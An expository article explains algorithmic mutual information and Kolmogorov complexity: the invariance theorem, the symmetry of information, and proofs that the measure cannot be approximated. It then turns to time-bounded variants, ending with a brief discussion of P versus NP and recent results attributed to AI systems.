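# Why algorithmic mutual information cannot be estimated efficiently, and which model-relative measures can

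## What algorithmic mutual information measures

Algorithmic mutual information measures how much two individual objects, such as two files, have in common. It is the number of bits by which knowing one object shortens the shortest computer program that outputs the other. The idea comes from algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently in the 1960s. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) traces Solomonoff's interest to induction, Kolmogorov's to information and Chaitin's to randomness, but all three came to measure the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. No algorithm can compute that length for every object, so in practice people substitute something computable, such as the size of a file compressor's output or the probability that a language model gives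 to a text.

### Shortest programs

A universal machine is a computer that can imitate every other computer, given a description of it. Any general-purpose programming language with unlimited memory will do. We fix one such machine, U, whose programs are strings of bits. The theory usually requires that no valid program is the beginning of another, so that the machine can tell where each program ends, even when two are joined end to end.

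The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x and halt.

A short loop can print a string x of a million 1s. The only part of the loop specific to x is the number one million, which takes 20 bits in binary and about 30 in a code that marks its own end. So K(x) is about 30 bits plus the fixed length of the rest of the loop. K is nearly as small for the first million binary digits of π, although they look like noise, because a program of fixed size computes them.

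A program can always print the results of a million fair coin tosses by containing the whole string, which takes a million bits plus about 40 to mark the length. A much shorter program almost never exists, as a counting argument in *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) shows. There are 2^n strings of length n but fewer than 2^(n-k) programs shorter than n-k bits, so fewer than a fraction 2^-k of the strings have a program that saves more than k bits. With k = 20, the chance that a million coin tosses have a description more than 20 bits shorter than the string is below one in a million.

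A machine that receives another string y as input may need a much shorter program to print x. The conditional complexity, written K(x|y), is the smallest number of bits that a program can have if it prints x with the help of y. If y is the record of a million coin tosses and x is the same record backwards, K(x) is about a million bits, but K(x|y) is only the length of a routine that reverses its input. If x records a million new tosses, y doesn't help, and K(x|y) is still about a million bits. The joint complexity K(x,y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both strings in a form that keeps them separate. It is about a million bits for the record and its reversal, and about two million for the two separate records.

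### Changing the machine

These quantities depend on U, because the shortest program for x can have different lengths in different languages. By the invariance theorem, however, for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that K_U(x) and K_V(x) differ by at most c for every string x.

The proof uses an interpreter to translate between languages. Let p be the shortest Java program that outputs x. A Java interpreter written in LISP, followed by p, is a LISP program that outputs x, so the LISP complexity of x exceeds the Java complexity by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument with the languages swapped gives the bound in the other direction. The interpreters are the same for every x, so the constant does not depend on x.

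Kolmogorov guessed in 1965 that complexity estimates from different "reasonable" universal machines should agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* can be treated as practically unique (quoted in Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004, *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*). A few hundred bits hardly matter for a text of millions of characters, but for a short string they can exceed everything else. Chaitin built a concrete universal machine in a dialect of LISP and worked out its constants in *The Limits of Mathematics*. On that machine K(x,y) is at most K(x) + K(y) + 56. For a string of n bits, K(x) is at most 2n + 140 and also at most n + K(n) + 441. At n = 100, the better of these two bounds is 340 bits, more than three times the length of the string. At n = 10,000 it is about 10,600 bits, an overhead of 6%, and at n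 = 1,000,000 the overhead is well under 0.1%.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the constant is small. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to give any chosen string s a complexity of only a few bits, by adding a rule to an ordinary universal machine so that one very short program triggers the long program that generates s. The new machine is still universal. Grünwald and Vitányi accept this consequence and call the theory "inherently asymptotic". Claims about how K grows as strings get longer have a meaning independent of the machine, but a claim that one particular string has complexity 57 means very little unless the machine is specified.

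### What two strings share

Algorithmic mutual information is the saving from describing two objects together:

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) - K(x,y).

Kolmogorov's original 1965 formula was K(x) - K(x|y), which is how much shorter the description of x becomes when y is available. It agrees with the symmetric formula, K(x) + K(y) - K(x,y), up to a small error, so y helps describe x about as much as x helps describe y. This property is called the symmetry of information. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026), a study of cellular automata (grids of cells that update by a fixed local rule), uses a version in which K(x,y) differs from K(y) + K(x|y) by at most c·log(n+2), where c is a constant and n is the combined length of the strings. Replacing K(x,y) with K(y) + K(x|y) in the symmetric formula gives Kolmogorov's formula, up to that error.

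Half of the proof is easy. The shortest program for y, followed by the shortest program that turns y into x, outputs the pair, so K(x,y) cannot be much larger than their combined length.

The other half follows from a counting argument. Let m = K(x,y), run all programs of length m in parallel, and list the pairs they output. The list has at most 2^m entries. Suppose y is the second member of between 2^l and 2^(l+1) of them. Given y, about l bits are enough to identify x by its position among those entries. At most 2^(m-l) strings can occur that often as a second member, so about m-l bits are enough to identify y. K(y) + K(x|y) is therefore at most m plus the few bits needed to state m and l, which are the logarithmic term. Kolmogorov and Leonid Levin, then his student, obtained the result in 1967.

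One cannot remove the logarithm so long as the free input is y itself. The obstacle is the number K(y). A string does not reveal its own complexity, and Grünwald and Vitányi (2010), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, note that for some strings of n bits it takes almost log n further bits to state it. The shortest program for y reveals both: run it to get y, measure it to get K(y). Call that program q. With q as the free input instead of y, the identity holds up to a constant,

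I(x:y) = K(x) - K(x|q) + O(1),

where O(1) stands for an error that does not grow with the strings. Peter Gács published this sharper version in 1974, and its proof is much harder.

For example, suppose we toss a fair coin 16,000 times and cut the record into a block s of 4,000 bits and two blocks a and b of 6,000 bits each. If x is s followed by a, and y is s followed by b, then x and y are random-looking strings of 10,000 bits with the same first 4,000 bits.

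Suppose x is s followed by a, and y is s followed by b, where s is 4,000 random bits and a and b are 6,000 random bits each, all chosen independently. Neither x nor y has a description much shorter than itself, so K(x) and K(y) are each about 10,000. A program that prints both strings needs to contain s only once, so K(x,y) is about 16,000, and the symmetric formula K(x) + K(y) - K(x,y) gives about 4,000 bits. Kolmogorov's formula, K(x) - K(x|y), gives the same result. A program that receives y as input can copy its first 4,000 bits and then print a, so K(x|y) is about 6,000, and the difference is again about 4,000 bits.

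Each "about" covers around 20 bits to tell the machine where the common block ends, similar amounts for the lengths of the strings, and the machine's own constants. On a machine like Chaitin's, these might total a few hundred bits, which is tolerable when the strings share 4,000. If every length in the example were divided by a hundred, the strings would share only 40 bits but the constants would stay the same, so the constants could exceed the quantity being measured.

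Algorithmic mutual information can differ greatly from the number of matching positions. The strings x and y agree in about 7,000 of their 10,000 positions, but two unrelated random strings of that length agree in about 5,000 and have almost no mutual information. Reversing y reduces the matches to about 5,000, while I(x:y) stays at 4,000 because a short program can undo the reversal. The measure also does not depend on what the shared bits mean. The common block here is random noise, and each of its bits counts as much as a bit of a shared theorem would.

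### A pair of objects and a distribution

The better-known notion of mutual information comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication of 1948, and it concerns random variables. Let X and Y be random variables with a known joint distribution P. The entropy H(X) is the average of log2(1/P(x)) over the possible outcomes, and it is essentially the smallest average number of bits in which a sender can transmit an outcome of X. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the same average for a receiver who already knows the outcome of Y. Shannon mutual information is the difference,

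I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y),

the average reduction in uncertainty about X from observing Y. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. The usual notation has a semicolon for Shannon's quantity and a colon for the algorithmic one.

The difference can be large in practice. Suppose a source holds two fixed files, each a record of a million coin tosses, and sends one or the other with equal probability. Let X be the file sent and Y a perfect copy. Shannon's I(X;Y) is one bit, because the receiver only needs to learn which of the two known files was sent. For the file x that arrives, I(x:x) = K(x), about a million bits. Both numbers are correct, but Shannon's calculation assumes that both parties already know the two possible files, while the algorithmic one assumes only the machine.

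Kolmogorov thought the probabilistic definition suited messages such as a stream of congratulatory telegrams. He did not see how to apply it to the information in a novel, or in a translation of the novel relative to the original, because there is no evident distribution from which the novel is drawn. Even where a distribution exists, Shannon's mutual information I(X;Y) is an average, and a particular outcome of Y can leave an observer more uncertain about X than before, which amounts to negative information. The algorithmic mutual information I(x:y) of a single pair never falls below zero by more than a constant. When pairs are drawn from a distribution with a short description, the mean of I(x:y) is close to I(X;Y).

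### Processing cannot add information

Take x and do something to it: sort it, translate it, feed it to any fixed program f. Can the result contain more information about y than x did? Levin proved that it cannot, beyond a constant. Vereshchagin (2019), in *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974*, puts it in one line:

I(f(x):y) ≤ I(x:y) + c,

where c depends on f and on neither string. The constant is roughly K(f), the length of the shortest program for f.

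Grünwald and Vitányi's comparison of the two theories gives the following argument. Let p be the shortest program for x and r the shortest program for f(x). Then K(y|p) is at most K(y|r) + K(f), up to a constant, because one can run p and then apply f. Subtracting each side from K(y) and using the exact form of the symmetry of information shows that the algorithmic mutual information between f(x) and y exceeds that between x and y by at most K(f) bits, up to a constant.

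Random processing is also unlikely to add much information about y. Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, first published in 1984, gives the intuition: "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!" A program that tosses coins may guess some bits of y, but the chance of gaining d bits this way is of the order of 2^-d.

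The choice of formula matters even though the two differ only slightly. Levin points out in *Rarity for Semimeasures* that conservation up to a constant fails for K(x) - K(x|y), even if the processing only cuts off part of x. For example, let x be the pair consisting of y and the number K(y). The shortest program for y yields both, so K(x) equals K(y) up to a constant. But a machine given only y still needs a description of K(y), which can take some 15 bits for a string of a million bits. K(x) - K(x|y) is then about 15 bits less than K(y). If the number is deleted and only y is kept, the formula gives K(y) in full, so the deletion has raised the "information" about y. The symmetric formula gives K(y) both times.

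Conservation is a useful test for any proposed substitute for I(x:y). Reformatting a file by a fixed simple rule changes I(x:y) by at most a constant, so if a practical score rises by more than that, the increase doesn't reflect a change in I(x:y). The same law applies to learning algorithms. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction (2026)* includes a theorem, under the heading "No information ex nihilo", that no procedure, deterministic or random, can reliably produce from nothing an object that has high mutual information with given data.

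### What would count as an efficient estimate

Here, a quantity is efficiently estimable if some procedure computes it to within a stated error, in time that grows at most polynomially with the length of the inputs and the reciprocal of that error. A procedure that relies on random samples must also have a stated probability of staying within the error. A procedure that takes n² steps needs a hundred million steps for a string of 10,000 bits, which a laptop does in a moment. Trying every program of up to 100 bits, by contrast, means running more than 10^30 programs.

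A file compressor quickly returns a number for any file, but the error is unknown without a bound on the distance between that number and K. *The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026), for example, gives a guarantee on both speed and error, but for a different quantity from Kolmogorov's I. It defines this quantity relative to a language model and estimates it from sampled runs of the model. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs, and the probability of missing a given margin falls exponentially with the number of runs.

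Algorithmic mutual information is useful for common questions that other measures handle badly. One is how similar two files are. Rudi Cilibrasi and Paul Vitányi's normalized compression distance, a practical tool, is an explicit approximation to an ideal distance based on K. It needs no list of features to compare, since in the ideal version any regularity that a program can exploit counts towards the similarity. Another question is how much content two works share when their wording differs, as in Kolmogorov's example of a novel and its translation, where a letter-by-letter comparison would find almost nothing in common.

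The most recent question is how much an input contributed to an output, for example how much a hint contributed to a proof, program or design that a language model produced. Pass remarks that the hint's length is a poor guide, because a short hint can be decisive and a long one useless or harmful. The classical formula, for a prompt p and an output z, is K(z) - K(z|p), the number of bits that the prompt saves in describing the output. This formula has two problems, which are that K is uncomputable and that it ignores running time. A short program can try all possible proofs in order until it finds one that works, so the first proof it finds has a tiny K(z), however long the search takes. The formula therefore assigns almost no value to a hint that spares the model the whole search.

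## Why no algorithm can approximate it

Kolmogorov wrote in 1965 that no algorithm can compute his complexity function, but gave no proof, as Vitányi notes in *How Incomputable Is Kolmogorov Complexity?* (2020). The standard proof adapts the Berry paradox. The phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters" has 57 letters, so it defines in under sixty letters a number that supposedly has no such definition. In English one can blame the vagueness of "definable", but the word has an exact meaning for programs, so the paradox can be turned into a proof.

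Suppose a 10,000-bit program computes K(x) for every string x. We can then build a second program that uses it to search all strings in order of length and print the first one whose complexity is at least a million. Such a string exists, because there are only finitely many programs shorter than a million bits. The second program consists of the first one, a search loop and the number one million, which takes about 30 bits to write down. It is therefore not much longer than 10,000 bits, yet it prints a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. A longer program for K leads to the same contradiction if we replace one million with a large enough number m, since writing down m takes only about log m bits (logarithms are to base two unless marked otherwise).

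Vitányi gives a stronger form of the proof, in which the algorithm may refuse to answer for some strings. If its answers are always right, it can still answer for only finitely many strings, because otherwise the loop could search among the ones it answers.

### Guesses that only fall

An algorithm can still approach K(x) from above. A program that stores an n-bit string x and prints it needs at most n + 2 log n + c bits, for some constant c, so the shortest program for x is in a finite list of candidates. The algorithm runs every candidate for one step, then every candidate for two steps, and so on. Its estimate at any point is the length of the shortest candidate that has printed x so far. The estimate never rises, and it equals K(x) once the shortest program has finished.

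No algorithm can always recognise when the guess is final. Some shorter candidate is usually still running, and it may run forever or later halt with x as its output. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell in general which programs eventually halt, a question known as the halting problem. A test that recognised the final guess, or a computable limit on the waiting time, would make K computable, which the Berry argument rules out. Vitányi adds that for any limit on the number of steps and any margin of error, the guess is still too high by more than that margin for infinitely many strings.

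A program approximates a quantity from above if its guesses only fall and converge to the quantity, and from below if they only rise and converge to it. K can be approximated from above but not from below. *The normalized algorithmic information distance can not be approximated* (Bauwens and Blinnikov, 2020) shows that any function that stays below K and can be approximated from below is bounded above by a constant. The proof is the Berry argument again. If the function took arbitrarily large values, a program could search for the first string whose rising guess reaches m and print it. The guess cannot fall later, so the string has complexity at least m, but the search describes it in about log m bits plus a constant, which is less than m when m is large.

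### What a formal system can prove

Chaitin applied the same reasoning to mathematical proof. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules from which a program can list all the theorems. Suppose such a system proves no false statements about K. For any number L, we can write a program that lists the theorems until it reaches one of the form "K(x) > L", for some string x, and then prints that x.

If the program that lists the theorems is 10,000 bits long, the whole search program is only slightly longer, since L adds only about log L bits. With L = 20,000, the search program is far shorter than L, so the string it prints would have complexity below 20,000, contradicting the system's proof that its complexity exceeds 20,000. The system therefore cannot prove that K(x) exceeds 20,000 for even one string.

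Yet nearly all such statements are true, because there are infinitely many strings but only finitely many programs of up to 20,000 bits. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, but the system cannot prove that its complexity exceeds 20,000. The theorem applies only when L is large compared with the system. For smaller L, the system can prove infinitely many such statements, for example that K(x) > 0 for every x.

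The argument also applies to I(x:y), because I(x:y) never exceeds K(x) by more than a constant. If the system proved "I(x:y) > L" for some pair and a large enough L, a short program could find the proof and print x, so K(x), and therefore I(x:y), would be too small for the statement to be true. For example, the system can easily prove that a copy of a million-bit file is perfect, but it cannot prove that the copy and the original share more than about 20,000 bits of information.

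### Why mutual information is harder than K

The formula I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) - K(x,y) adds two quantities that can be approximated from above and subtracts a third such quantity. Lowering the estimate of K(x) or K(y) therefore lowers the estimate of I(x:y), while lowering the estimate of K(x,y) raises it.

For example, let x be a block p of 4,000 bits followed by 6,000 random bits, and let y be a block q of 4,000 bits followed by 6,000 other random bits. Before the search finds any short programs, the guesses for K(x), K(y) and K(x,y) are 10,000, 10,000 and 20,000, so the estimate is 0. Then a 100-bit program that turns p into q finishes after a long computation. The guess for K(x,y) drops to 16,100 and the estimate rises to 3,900. Much later, a 200-bit program prints p from scratch. The three guesses become 6,200, 6,300 and 12,300, and the estimate drops to 200. There is no way to tell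 at any stage whether another short program is about to finish.

No method can avoid these reversals, even if its final value only has to be within n/4 of I(x:y) for strings of n bits. One proof covers guesses that only rise, and another covers guesses that only fall.

**From below.** Suppose a program produces rising estimates for every pair of strings, and these end within n/4 of I(x:y) whenever x and y have n bits. If both strings are x, the program estimates I(x:x), which equals K(x) up to a constant because the shortest program that prints x twice is only a constant longer than the shortest one that prints it once.

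Some x of n bits has K(x) of at least n, so the guesses for (x,x) must end at about 3n/4 or higher and pass n/2 at some point. Suppose we run the guesses for all pairs (x,x) of length n in parallel and stop at the first x whose guess passes n/2. The guesses only rise, so the final value for this x is above n/2. The true I(x:x) is therefore above n/4, and K(x) is at least n/4, up to a constant. But the search found x from n alone, so K(x) is at most about log n bits plus the fixed length of the search program. These bounds contradict each other when n is large enough. For n equal to a million, the lower bound is about 250,000 bits, while the upper bound is about 30 bits plus a constant.

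**From above.** The proof needs pairs that look unrelated for a very long time and then turn out to be closely related. Identical pairs don't work, because I(x:x) is essentially K(x), which can be approximated from above.

Suppose the program's guesses only fall and end within n/4 of I(x:y). Fewer than one in 128 pairs of n-bit strings has a joint description shorter than 2n - 7 bits, and K(x) and K(y) are each at most n + 2 log n + c, so I(x:y) is at most 4 log n plus a constant for more than 99% of pairs. When n is large, the guesses for all these pairs must end below n/2. Run the program on all pairs of length n in parallel until 99% of them have a guess below n/2, and let S be the set of pairs whose guesses are below n/2 at that moment. Because guesses only fall, every pair in S has a final guess below n/2 and a true I(x:y) below 3n/4.

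The string x XOR a has a 1 wherever x and a differ and a 0 wherever they agree. Each pair (x,y) has exactly one a for which y = x XOR a, namely x XOR y, which we call its shift. The 2^n possible shifts divide the pairs into groups of equal size. S contains at least 99% of all pairs, so it contains at least 99% of the group for at least one shift. Let a be the first such shift in alphabetical order. A program that contains n can find a by repeating the whole run, so K(a) is only about log n plus a constant.

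More than half of the n-bit strings have complexity at least n - 1, and the pair (x, x XOR a) is in S for at least 99% of strings x, so some x satisfies both conditions. Let y = x XOR a. Given a, we can compute x and y from each other, so K(y) and K(x,y) each differ from K(x) by at most about log n. Then I(x:y) is n minus a few multiples of log n. But the pair is in S, so I(x:y) is below 3n/4, which is impossible for large n.

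Both proofs still work if n/4 is replaced by any margin that is smaller than n/2 by more than some multiple of log n. A margin of about n/2 is trivial to achieve, because for n-bit strings I(x:y) lies between 0 and n, up to logarithmic terms, so a guess of n/2 for every pair is never off by much more than n/2. So no approximation from one side can guarantee appreciably better accuracy than this guess, which ignores both strings. The same limit applies to an ordinary algorithm that prints one number and stops, since its output never changes and so counts as an approximation from either side.

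### The normalized information distance

The published theorems concern a close relative of I(x:y), the normalized information distance, which is the larger of K(x|y) and K(y|x) divided by the larger of K(x) and K(y). The distance is near 0 when each string is easy to produce from the other, and near 1 when the strings are unrelated. The normalized compression distance is modeled on it. In *Normalized Information Distance is Not Semicomputable*, Terwijn, Torenvliet and Vitányi (2010) proved that no algorithm can approximate the normalized information distance from above or from below.

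A small distance corresponds to a large amount of shared information, so approximating the distance from above corresponds to approximating the shared information from below. The argument with identical strings therefore rules out approximating the distance from above. The distance from x to itself is about 1/K(x), so decreasing approximations to 1/K(x) would give increasing approximations to K(x), which no algorithm can compute for every x.

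To rule out approximation from below, Terwijn and colleagues prove a lemma about strings with short but slow programs. For any computable time limit t(n), let u be the first n-bit string that no program shorter than n bits prints within t(n) steps when given n as input. Such a string exists because there are 2^n strings of n bits and only 2^n - 1 shorter programs. Given n, a fixed program can find u by running all the shorter programs for t(n) steps, so u has a very short description. For an incompressible string v, let w = v XOR u. A short program can convert v into w and back by first computing u. But a program that converts v into w within the time limit would also quickly yield u, and by a time-limited version of the symmetry of information it needs nearly n bits.

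Suppose we could compute rising guesses that converge to the distance. For each pair of n-bit strings, we run them alongside the falling guesses for the numerator until the guess for the distance is at least the current numerator divided by n + 2 log n + c, which is always larger than the denominator. This must happen eventually for every pair, and the longest wait among all pairs of n-bit strings is a computable function of n. We use that function as the time limit in the lemma. When the wait for (v,w) ends, the guess for its numerator is still close to n, so the guess for its distance is already close to 1. Since the guesses for the distance never fall, they can't converge to the true distance, which is close to 0.

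An earlier version of the paper, *Nonapproximablity of the Normalized Information Distance* (Terwijn, Torenvliet and Vitányi, 2009), claimed that for n-bit strings no approximation from above comes within (log n)/n and none from below comes within 1/2. The 2010 text leaves these figures out. The argument for the margin from above treated an error of (log n)/n in 1/K(x) as an error of n/log n in K(x). When K(x) is close to n, the error in K(x) is really about n log n, which is no restriction because it is larger than K(x) itself. The margin of 1/2 is slightly too strong, because for a suitable universal machine the distance always lies between 0 and 1, so a constant guess of 1/2 is always within 1/2.

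Bauwens and Blinnikov proved that, for any margin smaller than 1/2, no algorithm can approximate algorithmic mutual information from above or from below. The 2009 claim about approximation from above was therefore true, although its proof was wrong, and the new result is much stronger than that claim.

### Guesses that move both ways

If the guesses may both rise and fall, they can converge to the exact distance. Ambos-Spies, Merkle and Terwijn (2017) proved in *Normalized Information Distance and the Oscillation Hierarchy* that no fixed number of changes of direction is enough for all pairs of strings. They build their strings like x and y in the example with the blocks p and q. The strings first look unrelated, then a link between two blocks appears, and then the blocks turn out to be compressible. Putting a much longer block after each one repeats this cycle any number of times.

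Bauwens and Blinnikov made this quantitative with a game between two players, Alice and Bob. Alice reveals short programs for strings of her choice. Bob maintains the estimates, and each time he must either revise one or use up one of his limited supply of short programs. Because Alice has a winning strategy, any method that converges to the exact distance needs at least on the order of n/log n reversals for some pairs of n-bit strings. Even if the estimates only have to end within ε of the distance, for some ε below 1/2, their total movement on some pair is at least (1-2ε)²/100 times log n for large n. This growth rate is right, because inserting decreasing estimates of complexity into the definition of the distance gives a total movement of at most 2 ln n plus a constant. The constant factor in the lower bound is tiny, so with ε = 1/4 and strings of a million bits the formula gives only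 0.05, but the bound grows without limit as n increases.

### Testing whether two strings are independent

Ambos-Spies and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide whether two random strings of the same length are independent. Here an n-bit string is random if no program shorter than n bits produces it. Two random n-bit strings are independent if, for at least one of them, producing it from the other takes a program of at least rn bits, where r is a small fixed fraction such as 1/10. The result holds even if the algorithm may give wrong answers, or none, whenever one of the strings is not random.

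If there were such an algorithm, one could use it to list pairs of strings, including infinitely many random pairs, such that every random pair on the list is independent. Suppose all programs run in parallel, and let σ be the last n-bit string found to have a program shorter than n bits. Given σ, one can run the programs until one shorter than n bits outputs σ. The n-bit strings that no such program has output by then are exactly the random ones, so one can find the first random pair of length n on the list. This describes both strings in about n bits, the length of σ. But two independent random strings need about n + rn bits between them, which is a contradiction for large n. A formal system that proves only true statements can therefore prove independence for only finitely many random pairs, because a program could list its theorems.

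Statisticians would usually accept a score that measures the evidence against independence. Bauwens and Terwijn study such scores in *Notes on sum-tests and independence tests*. In their setting, x and y are drawn separately, and each string z has probability 2^-K(z), so simple strings come up often. (The probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability of drawing nothing.) An independence test is a score d(x,y) for which the average of 2^d(x,y) over these draws is at most 1. If the strings really were drawn separately, a score of 20 or more therefore has a probability of at most one in a million. I(x:y) is itself such a test, because multiplying the probability of a pair by 2^I(x:y) gives exactly 2^-K(x,y), and these numbers add up to at most 1 over all pairs.

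Bauwens and Terwijn found that every independence test that can be approximated from below is bounded by some constant. This includes all computable independence tests, so no such test can give strong evidence of dependence for any pair.

Some tests that are approximable from above are more useful. One is K(x) + K(y) - K(x,y) with the last term restricted to programs that finish within a computable time limit. That term becomes computable, and the guesses for the other two only fall, so the score is approximable from above. It also never exceeds I(x:y), since a time limit can only make the last term larger. More generous time limits give better tests, but for every test that is approximable from above there is another that exceeds it by n - c log n bits, for some constant c, on infinitely many pairs of n-bit strings. These are again pairs of the form x and x XOR a, where a has a short but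 slow program. On pairs of nearly incompressible strings, I(x:y) is at least as high as any of these tests, up to a multiple of log n.

### Being right about most strings

These results all concern the worst case, and most strings are easy. A string's length is a good estimate of its complexity, within d bits for all but about 2^-d of strings. Ishkuvatov and Musatov's *On Approximate Uncomputability of the Kolmogorov Complexity Function* proves that no computable function that never understates the complexity can do much better. The fraction of strings whose complexity such a function overstates by more than d bits is at least a constant times 2^-d. With d = 10, the length is off by more than 10 bits for about one string in a thousand. Another function might be off by that much for only one in ten thousand, but that rate can't go to zero as the strings get longer.

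The proof sorts all n-bit strings by the function's value, highest first. More than half of the strings have complexity at least n - 1, and the function never underestimates complexity, so every string in the first half of the list has a value of at least n - 1. Suppose the function were off by more than d bits on fewer than a fraction 2^-(d+k) of the strings. Then at least one of the first 2^(n-d-k) strings, x, would have a value within d bits of its complexity, so its complexity would be at least n - d - 1. But its position in the list is enough to recover x and takes only n - d - k bits to write. For large enough k, that is fewer bits than the complexity of x, which is a contradiction.

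If the estimate may be off by up to d bits in either direction, the lowest possible failure rate is 2^(-2d), up to a constant factor. The trivial estimate of n - d for every string of length n achieves this rate.

Mutual information is also easy to estimate for most pairs. A guess of zero is right to within 4 log n bits plus a constant for 99% of pairs of n-bit strings. But this guess isn't useful in practice, because the pairs that people want to compare, such as a novel and its translation, are among the exceptions.

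### What an oracle would supply

Guesses can still converge to I(x:y). If we put the current falling guesses for K(x), K(y) and K(x,y) into the formula, the result settles on I(x:y) after finitely many steps, though we have no general way to tell when it has. Quantities that computed guesses settle on in this way are called computable in the limit. By Joseph Shoenfield's limit lemma, these are exactly the quantities that a machine could compute with an oracle for the halting problem, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program halts.

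With such an oracle, about 14 questions would determine K(x) for a string x of 10,000 bits. The first is whether a search for a program of at most 5,000 bits that prints x would ever succeed. The oracle can answer because the search is itself a program that halts only if it succeeds. If the answer is yes, the limit in the next question is 2,500 bits, and if it is no, 7,500, and so on. Determining I(x:y) would take a little over 40 questions.

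One can't do much better than 14. If a handful of yes-or-no answers were always enough to determine K(x), they would be a short description of K(x) given x. But for some strings of n bits that description takes almost log n bits, which is also why the symmetry of information needs its logarithmic term. Gács proved in 1974 that every length n has a string whose complexity takes at least log n - log log n bits, less a constant, to describe even when the string is given. His result is for plain complexity, a variant in which programs need not mark their own end. Bauwens and Alexander Shen later removed the log log n term. The bound can't go much higher, because complexity is at most about n and so can be written in about log n bits without using x. Vitányi describes most of the missing information as information about the halting problem.

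*Approximations of Kolmogorov Complexity* (Epstein, 2020) shows that a list of 2^N different numbers, each paired with its complexity, shares at least about N bits of information with the halting sequence, the infinite record of which programs halt. This gives another way to see that K is uncomputable. If K were computable, a program could print such a list from N alone, so the list would have a description of about log N bits, which is too short for it to share N bits with anything.

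Without an oracle, an algorithm can still narrow down the candidates for a short program that prints a given string. Vitányi describes an algorithm, found by Bauwens, Anton Makhlin, Nikolai Vereshchagin and Marius Zimand, that turns any n-bit string x into a list of about n² programs, at least one of which prints x and is within a constant of the shortest possible length. Later authors showed how to produce lists with this guarantee in polynomial time. No algorithm can always pick such a program from the list, because that program's length would give K(x) to within a constant. Ishkuvatov and Musatov cite a result of Richard Beigel and colleagues that if an algorithm instead lists possible values of K(x) and always includes the true one, the list's length must grow in proportion to n.

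## Why a time limit does not make it tractable

K is uncomputable because some of the programs that might print x never stop, and no algorithm can always tell which ones. A limit on running time removes this obstacle, since an algorithm can try every short program and stop each one at the limit. But the number of programs doubles with every extra bit of length, and if modern cryptography is secure, no efficient method can replace the search.

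### Limiting or charging for time

The time-bounded complexity K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps, where t is usually a polynomial in the string's length n, such as n². As t grows, K^t(x) falls until it reaches K(x), when the shortest program has time to finish. K^t(x) can be far larger than K(x). For example, the string u from the proof about the normalized information distance, the first n-bit string that no shorter program prints within the time limit, has a K^t of about n but a K of only about log n.

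Levin's measure needs no time limit chosen in advance because it includes running time. The Levin complexity Kt(x), written without the caret, is the smallest value of program length plus the base-two logarithm of running time among all programs that output x. Doubling a program's running time adds one bit to this sum. A hint that cuts the search for a proof from 2^200 steps to 2^50 therefore provides about 150 bits of information under Kt, but almost none under the classical formula based on K.

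Exhaustive search computes both K^t(x) and Kt(x). For K^t(x), the search runs all programs of one bit for t steps each, then all programs of two bits, and so on until one prints x. If K^t(x) = k, this takes fewer than 2^(k+1) runs. If Kt(x) = k, the search can find it by giving each program of l bits 2^(k-l) steps. The programs of each length then take 2^k steps in total, so the whole search takes about k·2^k steps. A computer that tried 10^18 programs a second would finish the 60-bit programs in about a second and the 100-bit programs in about 40,000 years. The shortest programs for ordinary files are thousands or millions of bits long.

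### If P equals NP

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. When t is polynomial in n, one such problem is whether some program of at most k bits prints x within t steps, because the program itself is the proof. If P = NP, a computer could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, and a binary search over k would find K^t(x) after a few such questions. A proof that K^t is hard to compute would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

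AI systems have proved several related results in 2026. In October OpenAI published a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) describes the proof. The hypothesis was that testing whether a logical formula with n variables, in a standard form called 3-SAT, can be made true takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. The new algorithm takes about 2^O(n log log n/√log n) steps, which is less than exponential but more than any polynomial. It also yields a general method for finding a solution in 2^O(T (log log T)³/√log T) steps whenever a computer can check proposed solutions in T steps.

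This hardly helps for K^t. Checking a candidate program takes about t steps, so T is at least t, while the exponent in exhaustive search is at most about n. With a limit of n² steps, the new method is therefore slower than trying every program. Even when t is close to n and the hidden constant is 1, the factor (log log T)³/√log T stays above 1 until T has hundreds of millions of binary digits, except for a few tiny values of T.

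In November Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, which *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) calls a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The result concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute a certain polynomial, and it doesn't settle whether P = NP. *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow, 2026) lists P versus NP among the problems AI has not solved.

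If computing K^t were NP-complete, meaning that every problem in NP reduced to it, then P ≠ NP would imply that K^t is hard to compute. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, a survey by Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira dated October 2026, lists the NP-completeness of K^t as unproved. As far as anyone has shown, K^t could therefore be easy to compute even if P ≠ NP.

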